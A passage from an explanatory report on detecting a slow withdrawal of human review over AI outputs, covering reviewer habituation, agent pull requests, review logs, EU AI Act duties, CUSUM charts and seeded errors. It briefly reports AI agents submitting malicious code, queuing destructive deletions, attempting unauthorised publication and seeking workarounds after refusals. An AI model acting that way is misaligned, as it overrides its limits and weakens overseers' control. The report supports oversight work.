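| Checked a risk specific to the task | 40 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the defect | 35 |
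| Recognised the defect | 30 |
| Fixed it | 26 |

They fixed the other two defects without going through all these stages. The largest drop was between the first two rows, where participants reran the supplied example or asked the agent to "check" its code without saying what to look for. In the billing task, a test with one charge and an equal refund would have exposed the error, because the balance should have been zero. In five cases, participants produced evidence of the defect but misread it.

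A log that recorded only whether a reviewer had run an extra test would have made the review look diligent in more than 90% of these tasks. Time spent on the task was more informative. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They also paused longer between keystrokes when they caught the defect, perhaps because they were reading.

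Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the silent defects, while beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents did not help, which weakens the case that long use of agents teaches people when to intervene. A visible failure seemed to make people more careful for a short time. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came right after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, so Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive.

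The tasks were short, and success rates ranged from 8% on one to 75% on another, so the overall rate depends heavily on which defects the researchers planted. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after seeing how their first solutions had performed. Programmers at work may not learn of a defect for months.

### Code that nobody else reviewed

Teams of programmers usually review finished work through pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that a colleague can read, comment on and approve before someone merges them. This review can be effective. In a 2026 test by the UK AI Security Institute, a human reviewer stopped malicious code that an AI agent had submitted to a real software project.

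Much AI-written code does not pass through such a review. Amplifying's *Coding Agents* tracks agents' pull requests in public repositories that belong to organisations or have some popularity. In a sample of 230 merged between early May and early June 2026, 44.3% had no human reviewer. In a later sample of 268, from mid-July to mid-August, the figure was 54.5%. With samples of this size, the true increase could be from about 1 to 19 percentage points. The increase may also reflect a different mix of agents, because in the earlier period people had reviewed 87.5% of Cursor's merged requests but only 33.3% of Claude Code's. Public records also don't show every review, such as when a programmer reads the agent's code before submitting it.

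Whether this is a withdrawal depends on how much review human-written code gets. Current 94.3's *Analysis of 802,979 GitHub pull requests reveals self-merge rates hit 71%*, a reposted press release, suggests that most programmers on the code-hosting site GitHub merge their own changes whether or not AI is involved. *On Autopilot?* (2026) offers a more direct comparison, among contributors who had not previously owned any of a project's code. These newcomers got more feedback than anyone else when they submitted human-written code but the least when they submitted code co-written with AI. Projects merged about 80% of these newcomers' AI co-written requests without explicit review.

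#### Reviewers over seven months

Evidence of how individual reviewers change over months is rare. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agents' pull requests on GitHub during 2025, using 11,429 of their reviews. Their approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth of their reviews to 42.4% in the last tenth, while comments on specific lines of code fell from 1.01 per review to 0.79. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient in general.

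The reviewers' trust may have been justified if the agents' code improved, but Yu and colleagues did not measure its quality directly. They favour habituation as the explanation, partly because the reviewers who approved more also commented less. But people comment mainly when they find problems, so better code would produce the same pattern. Yu and colleagues also found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval while the calendar date hardly did, which is evidence against a general improvement in the agents. But experience and date rise together for each reviewer, and half of the reviewers had 17 reviews or fewer, so the two effects are hard to separate. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), reports the same trend but uses the same data.

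Growing output adds to the pressure. Osmani's *Agentic Code Review* cites data from the analytics company Faros AI on 22,000 developers, whose median review time rose by more than 400% as their teams adopted AI heavily. Epoch AI examined merged changes in OpenAI's public Codex repository and found that on a small but growing share of days, one contributor's output would have taken an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. If reading code takes a fifth as long as writing it by hand, a colleague would need most of a working day to review one such day's output.

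#### What AI laboratories say about their own code

Anthropic makes auto mode the default for its own staff in Claude Code, and two employees told Willison that "almost every single person uses auto mode". Anthropic says the classifier has, for example, stopped Claude from publishing an internal report on a public code-sharing site after an upload failed. It also blocked deletions Claude had queued that would have cut off training jobs running on hundreds of graphics processors. These accounts concern an agent's actions while it works, and staff can still review the resulting code before merging it.

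Lenz quotes Google's Paige Bailey as saying that more than half of the code that the company's engineers check in each week, and that passes code review and stays in place, is AI-generated. Her statement implies a review step but doesn't specify who or what reviews the code, or how closely. The press release on GitHub's pull requests gives a "review engagement" rate of 53% for OpenAI's Codex repository. Neither figure is the share of a laboratory's AI-written code that a person reads before it goes into use, which is what would reveal a withdrawal of human review.

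### Amazon's case against constant approval

Some of Amazon's security engineers think it is a mistake to have people approve every action an agent takes. In The Next Web's *Amazon says human-in-the-loop AI oversight is failing because humans stop paying attention*, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, compares these approvals to alarms in an emergency room. A new nurse responds to every alarm, but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false ones and eventually misses a real emergency. Brandwine expects people who repeatedly approve agents' actions to do a good job at first, then an adequate one, and "pretty quickly" a poor one. The results from Anthropic's testers fit that description.

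Brandwine's alternative is "accountability end to end", in which whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for what it does. Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, so records show it acting on behalf of a named person. Layered permissions limit the agent through fixed bans on destructive actions, a maximum set of powers for each agent and narrower rules for each task. An agent set on deleting a database may still look for another way if a call is refused, and Brandwine says that explaining why the action is forbidden works much better than refusal alone.

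AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* advises organisations to put firm limits outside the model, where no prompt can override them, and to reserve human approval for serious actions such as payments or changes to valuable data. For each type of operation, the organisation records what the agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened. If the record is good, the organisation can replace prior approval with later review and eventually give the agent full autonomy. It should be ready to restore human oversight if results worsen. In separate guidance on coding agents, AWS recommends requiring approval of pull requests before changes reach production.

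This is close to how factory inspectors allow lighter checks once they have been earned and withdraw them after bad results. It works less well when reviewers already approve out of habit. A reviewer who clicks yes 97% of the time will appear to agree with the agent 97% of the time, and an organisation that counted this agreement as evidence would grant the agent autonomy because its reviewers had stopped reading. The record of what happened could correct this, but only if someone finds the errors that the reviewers approved.

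Similarly, making someone accountable for an agent gives them a reason to set it up carefully but doesn't stop a harmful action in progress. Hembree (2026), in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing*, adds that Amazon sells services for running agents and will sell more of them if customers drop manual approval. Anthropic, which supplied much of the evidence against permission prompts, has the same commercial interest. Both companies could still be right about how people behave, but that interest is a good reason for customers to repeat the tests with their own engineers before removing the prompts.

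## Review logs and the statistics that show a slow decline

Amazon's cloud division advises companies to record what an AI agent recommended, what the person decided and what happened afterwards. A full review log also records who or what reviewed each output, for how long and on what evidence. To reveal a quiet withdrawal, the log must include the outputs nobody reviewed. An organisation can then detect a decline too slow to notice from week to week, if it compares the figures with a fixed starting point.

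*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), drew on three workshops and 87 papers and found no agreed standards for monitoring AI systems in use. Problems with how people interact with AI came up more in the workshops than in the papers, and the report suggests that researchers may have neglected the subject. One participant asked how to document the way users' behaviour changes as they work with a system, and the slide into rubber-stamping is one such change.

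### What to record

The log needs an entry for every output, made when the system produces it. If the software creates an entry only when a reviewer opens a case, the log omits the cases that never reached a reviewer, and nobody can calculate coverage. The organisation can check that the log is complete by comparing its total with a separate count, such as the number of decision letters it posted.

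| Entry | Why it matters |
|---|---|
| The AI's answer, its confidence and the model version | Helps to tell a change in the model from a change in the reviewers |
| The routing rule, its version and its result | Explains why the case did or didn't go to a reviewer |
| The reviewer, as a named person or a model and version | Keeps automated review out of the coverage figure |
| Any answer the reviewer gave before seeing the AI's | Shows how often the two disagree and who gives way |
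| Documents and images opened | Shows whether the reviewer had the evidence on screen |
| Start time, end time and active time | Exposes reviews too short to be real |
| The decision and the reason | Gives the override rate |
| The final outcome | Shows whether the objection took effect and whether it was right |

The log needs separate entries for the reviewer's decision and the final outcome because managers may reverse an objection. If reviewers object to 300 outputs in a month and managers reverse 120 of those objections, the override rate will still look healthy. But if all 300 objections were right, only 180 of them stood, so authority is only 0.6.

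*EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, an article from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, warns companies that an organisational chart does not prove oversight. It asks them to name a reviewer and document that person's authority, the trigger for intervening, the escalation route and what happened when the system behaved abnormally. This evidence is useful, but a record limited to abnormal behaviour would miss a slow decline in which no single case looks unusual.

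Even a detailed log can be wrong about who did the reviewing. *AI's human in the loop means you* (McClune, 2026) recounts a report that several contractors paid to grade answers for OpenAI lost their jobs for having AI do the grading. A log that identified reviewers by their logins would have listed that work as human.

With AI agents, one case can involve dozens of steps in several systems. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a chain of records running from the source data through the recommendation and decision to the action and its effects. Each time one agent hands work to another, a new entry is added. Such a chain is hard to assemble. Participants in NIST's workshops complained about logging across distributed systems, where each component may keep its own log. Putting the same case number in every log would at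 least let an examiner link them.

### Signed records for changed settings

The log of outputs shows that coverage has fallen but may not show why. A drop from 10% to 5% could come from a new threshold, a new model with higher confidence scores, or twice the volume with the same staff. A single change to a sampling rate or threshold also affects far more cases than any single review.

Each change should therefore have its own record, with the old and new values, the date, the reason, the evidence, the expected effect on coverage and the approver's signature. Because every output's entry includes the version of the routing rule, software can check each day for versions that have no signed record. An unwritten practice like U.S. Bank's triage of wire alerts would show up as soon as the software applied it.

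Insurance Thought Leadership's *Why Human Audits of AI Decisions Fail* argues that an insurer that reduces review because a process has proved reliable should be able to show the evidence for that decision. Its list of events that should trigger closer scrutiny includes a spike in overrides but not a drop, even though withdrawing review would normally cause a drop.

In *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a paper on AI in software security, Ghanem (2026) recommends that organisations handle growing volume by openly widening the set of actions that software may take alone, rather than by having people approve the same actions with less attention. A named person, independent of the team that builds or runs the models, would make and record each widening. This helps detection because a signed decision, unlike a gradual loss of attention, has a date and an author.

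### Making alterations visible

An organisation that keeps its own log can rewrite it. One participant in the NIST workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. Tamper-evident logging partly addresses this problem by letting an outsider detect alterations, though it does not prevent them.

The method uses a hash function, which turns any text into a short string that serves as its fingerprint. The same text always gives the same fingerprint, changing one character gives a completely different one, and nobody can feasibly construct another text with the same fingerprint. The software calculates the fingerprint of the first entry and copies it into the second, then calculates the fingerprint of the second entry, including the copied string, and copies that into the third, and so on.

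If someone later changes the review time in the first entry from 4 seconds to 140, that entry's fingerprint no longer matches the copy in the second entry. To hide the change, they must alter the second entry, which changes its fingerprint too, and then every entry after it.

A person with control of the whole log could do this in minutes. The organisation therefore sends the newest fingerprint every day to an outsider, such as an auditor or a timestamping service. The outsider learns nothing about the cases from it. If an auditor recalculates the chain a year later and a day's fingerprint doesn't match the one sent that day, somebody has changed the log since.

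The chain protects entries only after the software has written them. It cannot stop a reviewer from recording a false reason, or reveal a case that never entered the log, so the organisation still needs to compare the log with an outside count.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act has special rules for high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit scoring, education and medicine. It distinguishes providers, which develop a system or sell it under their own name, from deployers, which use it. Four of its articles bear on review logs:

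| Article | Duty |
|---|---|
| 12 | The system must be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime |
| 14 | The provider must design the system so that people can oversee it, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it |
| 19 | Providers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months |
| 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to competent people, monitor the system and keep the logs under their control for at least six months |

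The AI Act's *Article 12* specifies what logs must contain for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as matching faces in a crowd to a database. Those logs must record when each use started and ended, the database searched, the input that produced a match and the people who verified the result. *Article 14* requires at least two competent people to confirm such a match separately before the deployer acts on it, with exceptions in areas such as law enforcement and border control.

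For other high-risk systems, the articles are much vaguer. The log must help people identify risks and monitor the system's operation, but it need not record who the reviewer was, whether the reviewer was a person or a model, how long the review took, or what evidence was opened. No article sets a minimum for coverage or review time, or requires anyone to test whether either has declined. Article 14 addresses automation bias only by requiring providers to enable overseers to remain aware of it.

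The duty to keep logs covers the AI system, but reviewers often work in separate case-handling software. A lender could keep every score its credit model produced and have no record of who read the applications. *Article 26*, as reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also lets financial institutions meet the duty to monitor a system by following the internal governance rules in existing financial law.

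Six months of logs is too short a record for studying a slow decline. Suppose reviewers override 6% of outputs and the rate falls by 0.1 percentage points a week. An investigator who arrives after a year may find logs that go back only to week 26, when the rate had already fallen to 3.4%. An organisation can preserve the earlier rates by keeping weekly totals for years, even if it deletes the individual entries.

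#### When the duties apply

None of these four articles applies to high-risk systems yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which took effect in July, left their wording alone but postponed them, because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. The new dates are:

- **2 December 2027**, instead of 2 August 2026, for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring.
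- **2 August 2028**, instead of 2 August 2027, for AI in products that already need outside safety assessment under EU law, such as many medical devices.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date, and new units of the same models, remain exempt until their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities lose the exemption on 2 August 2030. A company could presumably halve its reviewing team and keep the exemption, because the system's design would not change.

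The requirements could still become more precise or weaker. The amended Act requires the European Commission to write guidelines on applying Articles 12, 14 and 26. These guidelines could specify what a review log should contain. The Commission can also limit Articles 12, 14 and 19 for some products where other EU safety laws protect people equally well.

### Three indicators

An organisation with a complete log can calculate three figures each week. The first is coverage, the share of outputs that people reviewed. If a system produces 50,000 outputs in a month and the log marks 12,000 as reviewed, but a model reviewed 9,000 of those, coverage is 6% rather than 24%.

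The second statistic is the share of reviews shorter than the minimum reading time. If a decision depends on 600 words of evidence and nobody on the team can read faster than 400 words a minute, a review of less than 90 seconds cannot have covered all the evidence. For scans and other images, the organisation can time careful reviewers on typical cases and use the fastest time as the minimum. Each type of case needs its own minimum.

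Averages are less useful than the share of short reviews. Ghanem suggests comparing the median review time with the time available, but if reviewers rubber-stamp 40% of cases in five seconds and spend about three minutes on each of the others, the median may still be close to three minutes. The mean is easier to distort. If 20 reviews take five seconds each and one more screen is left open for an hour, the mean rises to nearly three minutes. The share of short reviews would be 40% in the first example and 95% in the second. Cigna's scorecards, which counted cases per doctor, were a crude version of this indicator.

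The third indicator compares the override rate with the system's measured error rate. Ghanem writes that an operator who never overrides a system with a known error rate is not reviewing, whatever the official process. That is right if the operator has seen enough cases, because a small batch may contain no errors.

The comparison also puts a ceiling on what review can be achieving, because reviewers cannot stop more errors than they override outputs:

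share of errors stopped ≤ overrides ÷ errors

If a system makes 2,000 errors in a month and reviewers override 400 outputs, they have stopped at most 20% of the errors. Estimating the total number of errors requires people to check a separate random sample, because the reviewers' corrections don't include the errors they missed.

#### Why a falling override rate is ambiguous

According to Insurance Thought Leadership, NIST's guidance on managing AI risk recommends keeping statistics on overrides. These statistics are hard to interpret on their own. The table shows three ways overrides could fall from 6% to 4% of 1,000 reviewed outputs.

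| Situation | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Correct outputs overruled | Override rate | Errors missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 60 | 40 | 20 | 6% | 20 |
| The model improves | 30 | 20 | 20 | 4% | 10 |
| Reviewers miss more errors | 60 | 20 | 20 | 4% | 40 |
| Reviewers stop overruling correct outputs | 60 | 40 | 0 | 4% | 20 |

A manager who sees only the override rate cannot tell the best of these changes from the worst. The measured error rate identifies the better model, because it falls to 3% in that case and stays at 6% in the other two. To tell those two apart, the organisation has to check whether the overrides were correct. Half are correct when reviewers miss more errors, and all are correct when reviewers stop overruling correct outputs.

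In the first row, the override rate and the error rate are both 6%, yet the reviewers miss a third of the errors. Matching rates therefore do not prove that review is good. Only a direct test of the catch rate, using errors the organisation already knows about, can show whether it is.

### Finding a slow decline

Suppose reviewers handle 1,000 cases a week and override 6% of them at first, and their override rate then falls by 0.1 percentage points each week. Random variation in the weekly rate is much larger than this decline. Its typical size, the standard error, is √(0.06 × 0.94 ÷ 1,000), or about 0.75 percentage points.

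A manager might compare each week's override rate with the average of the previous four weeks. The expected drop is only 0.25 points, while the standard error of the comparison is about 0.84 points. Because the average falls along with the weekly rate, the expected drop would still be 0.25 points after a year, when reviewers would be overriding 0.8% of outputs.

With a fixed baseline of 6%, the gap grows every week. If the organisation raises an alarm when a single week falls three standard errors below the baseline, the expected figures reach that point in week 23. It can do better by adding up the smaller gaps from earlier weeks. This is the idea of the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, which the British statistician E. S. Page proposed in 1954 for monitoring industrial production. It works as follows:

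1. Take the baseline from a period when there was good evidence that review worked.
2. Each week, subtract the override rate from the baseline and divide by the standard error.
3. Subtract an allowance of 0.5, so that small random dips do not accumulate.
4. Add the result to a running total, and reset the total to zero if it becomes negative.
5. Raise an alarm when the total passes 5.

As a formula, with *x* for the week's override rate in per cent:

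new total = the larger of 0 and [old total + (6 − *x*) ÷ 0.75 − 0.5]

If each week's figure exactly followed the expected decline, the chart would develop like this:

| Week | Override rate | Shortfall in standard errors | After the allowance | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.9% | 0.13 | −0.37 | 0 |
| 4 | 5.6% | 0.53 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| 6 | 5.4% | 0.80 | 0.30 | 0.50 |
| 8 | 5.2% | 1.07 | 0.57 | 1.50 |
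| 10 | 5.0% | 1.33 | 0.83 | 3.03 |
| 11 | 4.9% | 1.47 | 0.97 | 4.00 |
| 12 | 4.8% | 1.60 | 1.10 | 5.10 |

The alarm comes in week 12, when the override rate has fallen to 4.8%. No week up to then is as much as two standard errors below the baseline. Real figures would scatter around this path, so the alarm could come a few weeks earlier or later. If the override rate stayed at 6%, a chart with these settings would give a false alarm about once every 18 years on average.

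If every override was right and the fall in overrides is entirely due to reviewers missing errors, they have missed 78 extra errors by week 12 and would have missed a total of 1,378 by the end of the year.

An alarm shows that the override rate has fallen, but not why. The chart's running total was last at zero in week 3, which suggests the decline began around then. An investigator could start with the signed changes from around that time, then look at the measured error rate and the share of short reviews.

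#### Choosing the baseline and the interval

Participants in the NIST workshops identified missing baselines and missing thresholds for acting on a deviation as gaps in current monitoring. A baseline from a period when reviewers were already rubber-stamping would make poor review the standard. Frequent resets are just as harmful, because if a company updates its model every month and restarts the chart each time, the running total in this example will never get far above zero. A reset should require a signed record with evidence that the new model's error rate is lower.

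The participants also asked how often to monitor, and Rao and colleagues leave the question open. In this example, the interval matters less than the baseline. A CUSUM chart of monthly figures would signal after four months, about four weeks later than the weekly chart. The number of reviews matters more than the interval. For a team with 250 reviews a week, the standard error is twice as large, and the chart would signal in about week 20, with overrides at 4%.

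### When the figures mislead

A change in the mix of cases can look like a change in how people review them. Suppose an insurer's reviewers override 10% of complex claims and 2% of simple ones, and handle equal numbers of each. The overall override rate is 6%. If complex claims shrink to a quarter of the total, the rate falls to 4%, even though the reviewers behave as before.

The opposite shift can hide a real decline. If complex claims grow to three quarters of the total while reviewers override each type a quarter less often, the overall rate stays at 6%. A separate chart for each type would show the decline, but each chart would have fewer cases, so the alarms would come later. Alternatively, the insurer can calculate the override rate it would expect from each week's mix of claims and chart the difference between the actual and expected rates.

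Time on screen is only a rough guide to attention, because a reviewer can open a file and leave the desk. The software can stop the timer after a minute or two without scrolling or typing, but it will then also exclude time that a careful reviewer spends thinking. It helps to log which documents the reviewer opened as well, since three minutes with a scan on screen is little evidence of a proper review if the reviewer never opened the earlier scan needed for comparison.

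The figures become less reliable once people have targets to meet. Rao and colleagues report that workshop participants raised Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop working when people are under pressure to improve it. If managers insist that no review take less than 90 seconds, some reviewers will wait until 91 before clicking. An analyst might spot a cluster of reviews just above the minimum. A target for overrides is worse, because reviewers can meet it by rejecting correct outputs, which harms applicants.

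A log that records every click and pause also puts reviewers under close surveillance. The European Commission's *Article 26* summarises a duty to tell workers and their representatives about a high-risk AI system used in their workplace. Because that duty concerns the AI system, it may not cover a log of the reviewers' own behaviour. Data protection law applies to such a log separately.

Team totals are less intrusive, but they can hide one careless reviewer. If one of ten reviewers rubber-stamps everything and the others are careful, short reviews make up only 10% of the team's total. An organisation could replace names with codes and let only an independent investigator match the codes to names after an alarm. Anyone with the staff rota could still often work out who was reviewing at a given time. Using the log for routine discipline would make the data less reliable, because reviewers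 who expect to be penalised for every short review have a strong reason to leave the screen open.

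## Seeded errors and blind second reviews

Logs can show that reviewers are spending less time or overriding fewer outputs, but not how many errors they miss. To measure the catch rate directly, an organisation needs cases whose correct answer it knows or can establish independently. It can use seeded errors, which are known mistakes placed among real cases, and count how many the reviewers catch. It can also arrange blind second reviews, in which another person repeats some of the work without seeing the first reviewer's answer or the AI's. Airports have used seeded errors for more than twenty years. Laboratories that screen for cervical cancer have long used second reviews and have learned which mistakes to avoid.

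### Fictional bombs in real bags

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for weapons that hardly ever appear. People are worse at spotting rare things, so long runs of harmless bags make a real bomb easier to miss. Route Fifty's *Is that a gun or just a security test?* (2000) describes threat image projection, a partial remedy that the US Federal Aviation Administration was then introducing. The software occasionally inserts a pre-recorded X-ray of a gun, knife or bomb into the image of a real passenger's bag.

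A screener who suspects a prohibited item presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fictional. If it was, the screener examines the bag again without it, because the bag might also contain a real threat. If it wasn't, staff search the bag. The system records every hit and miss. European Union rules require extra training for screeners whose hit rate, the airport equivalent of a catch rate, falls below a set level.

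*Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1.2 million of these tests, taken by 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. It compared the results with 1,184 covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. Screeners who did better on the projected images also did better on the covert tests, with nearly 50% higher odds of passing for each standard deviation increase in their projection score.

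However, the scores overstated how much screeners caught. Screeners found 79% of the items in the covert tests, but their hit rate on projected images was higher and rose to roughly 90%. An organisation that plants errors should therefore be wary of treating the result as the true catch rate. Comparing reviewers with each other, or the same team over time, is safer.

Projection data can reveal a decline that a log of decisions would not. CASRA (2018), a Swiss research centre on airport security, describes a study in which screeners with a high workload began to miss more projected items after ten minutes. But over the four years that Buser and colleagues studied, the average hit rate rose. Regular testing, feedback and training may have kept screeners sharp, and the screeners may also have come to recognise the test images. An average screener saw nearly 700 projections a year, drawn from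 roughly 2,000 images that showed at most about 500 different objects, each from four angles. The airport replaced as little as 10% of the images a year.

### Planting errors in an AI pipeline

The best seeded errors are based on the system's own past mistakes, which an organisation can collect from complaints and audits. *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes* (2026), a test of software that writes up medical consultations, modelled its 20 deliberate errors on documented ones. The deliberate errors included omissions as well as wrong or added words.

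Test designers can easily forget to include omissions among the seeded errors. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewing systems. The best system caught 71, and all of them together caught 93. In all seven that they missed, Litvak had deleted information. *For the record* (2026), a review of AI-drafted medical notes, suggests that people also find omissions hard to spot, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A test made only of wrong figures and names would probably overstate how many errors reviewers catch.

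The errors should also vary in difficulty. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) used subtle, clear and blatant errors and spread them over several copies of each paper, so that no copy had suspiciously many. It also included clean copies to count false alarms. Without clean cases, a reviewer who rejects everything would get a perfect score. Buser and colleagues could not count false alarms at their airport, because screeners also stopped many bags for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

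Staff may invent errors that are easier to spot than the AI's own. Ghanem proposes checking for this by dividing the share of the AI's own errors that a reviewer misses by the share of independently seeded errors they miss. If a reviewer misses 40% of the AI's errors and 20% of the seeded ones, the ratio is 2. This means that either the seeded errors are too easy or the reviewer shares some of the AI's misconceptions.

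Seeded cases should arrive through the normal queue and in the usual format, at unpredictable times. Reviewers can know that testing takes place, as the airport's screeners did, provided they don't know which cases are tests. A catch should count only if the reviewer identifies the planted mistake, since a reviewer might reject the case for an unrelated reason. The organisation can also track each correct objection until release. If managers reverse some of them, the test has also exposed a problem with reviewers' authority.

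A seeded error is simple to remove at an airport, because the bomb appears only in the X-ray image. But a fictitious loan application or test result could trigger a letter, a payment or a treatment. One safeguard is to keep a list of seeded cases outside the reviewers' software and have the release step check every case against it. If the list is unavailable, no cases should be released. The organisation must also keep seeded cases out of its statistics and training data. Thirty seeded errors among 3,000 cases would raise the apparent error rate by one percentage point.

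The results also help estimate how many real errors reviewers missed. Suppose reviewers catch 24 of 30 seeded errors, or 80%, and find 12 real errors in the same month. If both kinds are equally hard to spot, about 15 real errors reached the reviewers (12 ÷ 0.8), and they missed about three.

### How many seeded errors are enough

Luck has a large effect on small tests. Suppose a reviewer normally catches 80% of errors, and the organisation plants 30 and raises an alarm if the reviewer catches 19 or fewer. The chance of catching exactly *k* errors out of *n*, with a catch rate of *p*, is:

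(*n* choose *k*) × *pᵏ* × (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Here "*n* choose *k*" is the number of ways to pick *k* errors from *n*. The probability of an alarm is the sum of the probabilities of every result from 0 to 19. The table compares this test with a smaller and a larger one.

| Seeded errors | Alarm if the reviewer catches | False alarm at a catch rate of 80% | Alarm after a fall to 70% | Alarm after a fall to 50% |
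|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 or fewer | 3.3% | 15% | 62% |
| 30 | 19 or fewer | 2.6% | 27% | 95% |
| 200 | 150 or fewer | 5% | 95% | Nearly 100% |

Thirty seeded errors are enough to expose a reviewer who has largely stopped looking, but they will usually miss a fall from 80% to 70%. To detect that smaller fall with a 5% risk of a false alarm and a 5% risk of missing it, the organisation needs about 200:

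*n* = [1.645 × (√(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.7 × 0.3)) ÷ (0.8 − 0.7)]² ≈ 199

The figure 1.645 is the number of standard errors that leaves 5% of a normal distribution in one tail.

At 30 seeded errors a month, a single reviewer would need almost seven months to see 200, while a team of ten would need to see only 20 each. The team's result usually matters more for detecting a quiet withdrawal. If the organisation tests all ten reviewers individually with 30 errors each, and each has an 80% catch rate, there is a 23% chance that at least one triggers a false alarm. Testing flagged reviewers again before acting on the result would prevent nearly all of these mistakes.

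Ranking reviewers takes more data than catching a collapse. Psychologists measure the quality of a ranking by its reliability, the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between people rather than from chance. Buser and colleagues found that about 100 projected images per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, which is enough for a first indication. They recommend at least 0.8 when the score has consequences for the individual. The Spearman–Brown formula, which fitted their data well, predicts the reliability of a test *k* times as long:

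new reliability = *k* × old ÷ [1 + (*k* − 1) × old]

Doubling the test from 100 images to 200 should raise reliability from 0.7 to about 0.82. But as the average hit rate rose and the screeners' scores became more similar, the number of images needed for a reliability of 0.7 rose from 93 to 189. In the last half-year, reaching 0.9 would have taken 728 images, more than any screener saw. Buser and colleagues advise airports to replace easy images when the average hit rate approaches 90%.

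Planting errors also changes what the organisation is measuring. If 0.5% of a reviewer's 3,000 monthly cases are wrong, adding 30 seeded errors triples the number the reviewer sees, from 15 to 45. That probably makes the reviewer more alert, which is one reason airports do it, but it also means the catch rate from the last test may not hold after testing stops.

### Trials with AI-assisted workers

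In a trial by Biro and colleagues (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2025), primary care physicians reviewed AI-drafted replies to patients, some of which contained errors. Three quarters of the physicians considered the drafts safe. On average, the physicians missed two thirds of the erroneous drafts, according to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*. But they sent 35% to 45% of the erroneous drafts entirely unedited, according to epocrates, a medical reference service, so in many cases they must have changed the draft and left the error in. An organisation that treated every edit as a sign of careful review would have overestimated how many errors the physicians caught.

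Catch rates were also low in the trials of permission prompts and silent code defects described earlier. In a preliminary study for the code-defect trial, Dissanayake and colleagues observed 12 users who accepted plausible outputs without checking them thoroughly and recognised their lapses only afterwards. This supports telling reviewers about a missed test immediately, as airports do, since they may not otherwise learn that they are missing anything.

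These trials were too short to show whether people miss more errors each month. An organisation could find out by regularly planting errors in its own queue.

### What cervical screening taught laboratories about second reviews

A cervical smear is a slide of cells that a trained reader searches under a microscope for changes that could lead to cancer. As with AI outputs, nearly all cases are normal, and a missed abnormality can stay hidden for years. In 1987 Walt Bogdanich of The Wall Street Journal reported that some American laboratories overloaded their readers, paid them by the slide and missed cancers. Congress responded with the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988.

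Under the federal rules that followed, nobody may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours. *Informatics applied to cytology* calculates this as 12.5 slides an hour over an eight-hour day. Roberson (2012) quotes a provision that laboratories must not use the maximum as a performance target. Each reader also has a personal limit, often lower, which a supervisor reassesses at least every six months based on the reader's results.

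Laboratories must also rescreen at least 10% of the cases that readers call negative. The sample must include both randomly chosen cases and cases from patients at higher risk. The Wadsworth Center (2016), New York State's public health laboratory, included the same mixture in its proposed standards. Rescreened slides count towards the second reader's own daily limit, so a laboratory can't add the checks to a full day's work. Rescreening is supposed to show whether readers make good use of the time that the limit protects for each review.

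#### Why rescreening missed poor readers

The rescreening was a weak test. Renshaw, Brimo and Auger (2009), in *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology*, write that most laboratories using it reported catch rates well above 95%, while large blinded studies found about 80%. In one trial they cite, the rescreeners knew that a colleague had already called every slide negative. They found only 30% of the abnormal slides that first readers had missed, and none of those with more serious abnormalities.

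Suppose a reader examines 10,000 slides, of which 300 are abnormal, and catches 240 of them. The other 60 are among the 9,760 slides marked negative, so a 10% sample of those contains about six. A rescreener who catches 30% of the six will find about two (1.8 on average). Scaling up to the whole caseload gives an estimate of 18 missed slides and a catch rate of 93%, when the true rate is 80%. If the reader had caught only 60% of the abnormal slides, the rescreener would find about four. At 100 slides a day, the laboratory would need five months to collect these counts, and chance could easily produce the difference between two and four.

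Some laboratories in Canada and the United Kingdom use rapid prescreening, in which a colleague looks at each slide briefly before the full reading and records whether it seems abnormal. The full reader doesn't see that answer, and a pathologist settles disagreements. Because the prescreener sees all the abnormal slides, including those the full reader will catch, the laboratory can measure the prescreener's catch rate and correct for it. If prescreeners flag 120 of the 240 abnormal slides that full readers catch, their catch rate is 50%. If they also flag 30 abnormal slides that full readers miss, the full readers probably missed about 60.

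Renshaw and colleagues applied this method to 51,792 smears at a Montreal hospital. The laboratory caught 85% of abnormal slides in the first eight months and 88% in the next eight, but individual readers ranged from 64% to 100%. Some of that spread is luck, since one reader handled only 281 slides. The correction assumes that the two readers make errors independently. If both find the same slides difficult, the true number of misses is higher than the estimate.

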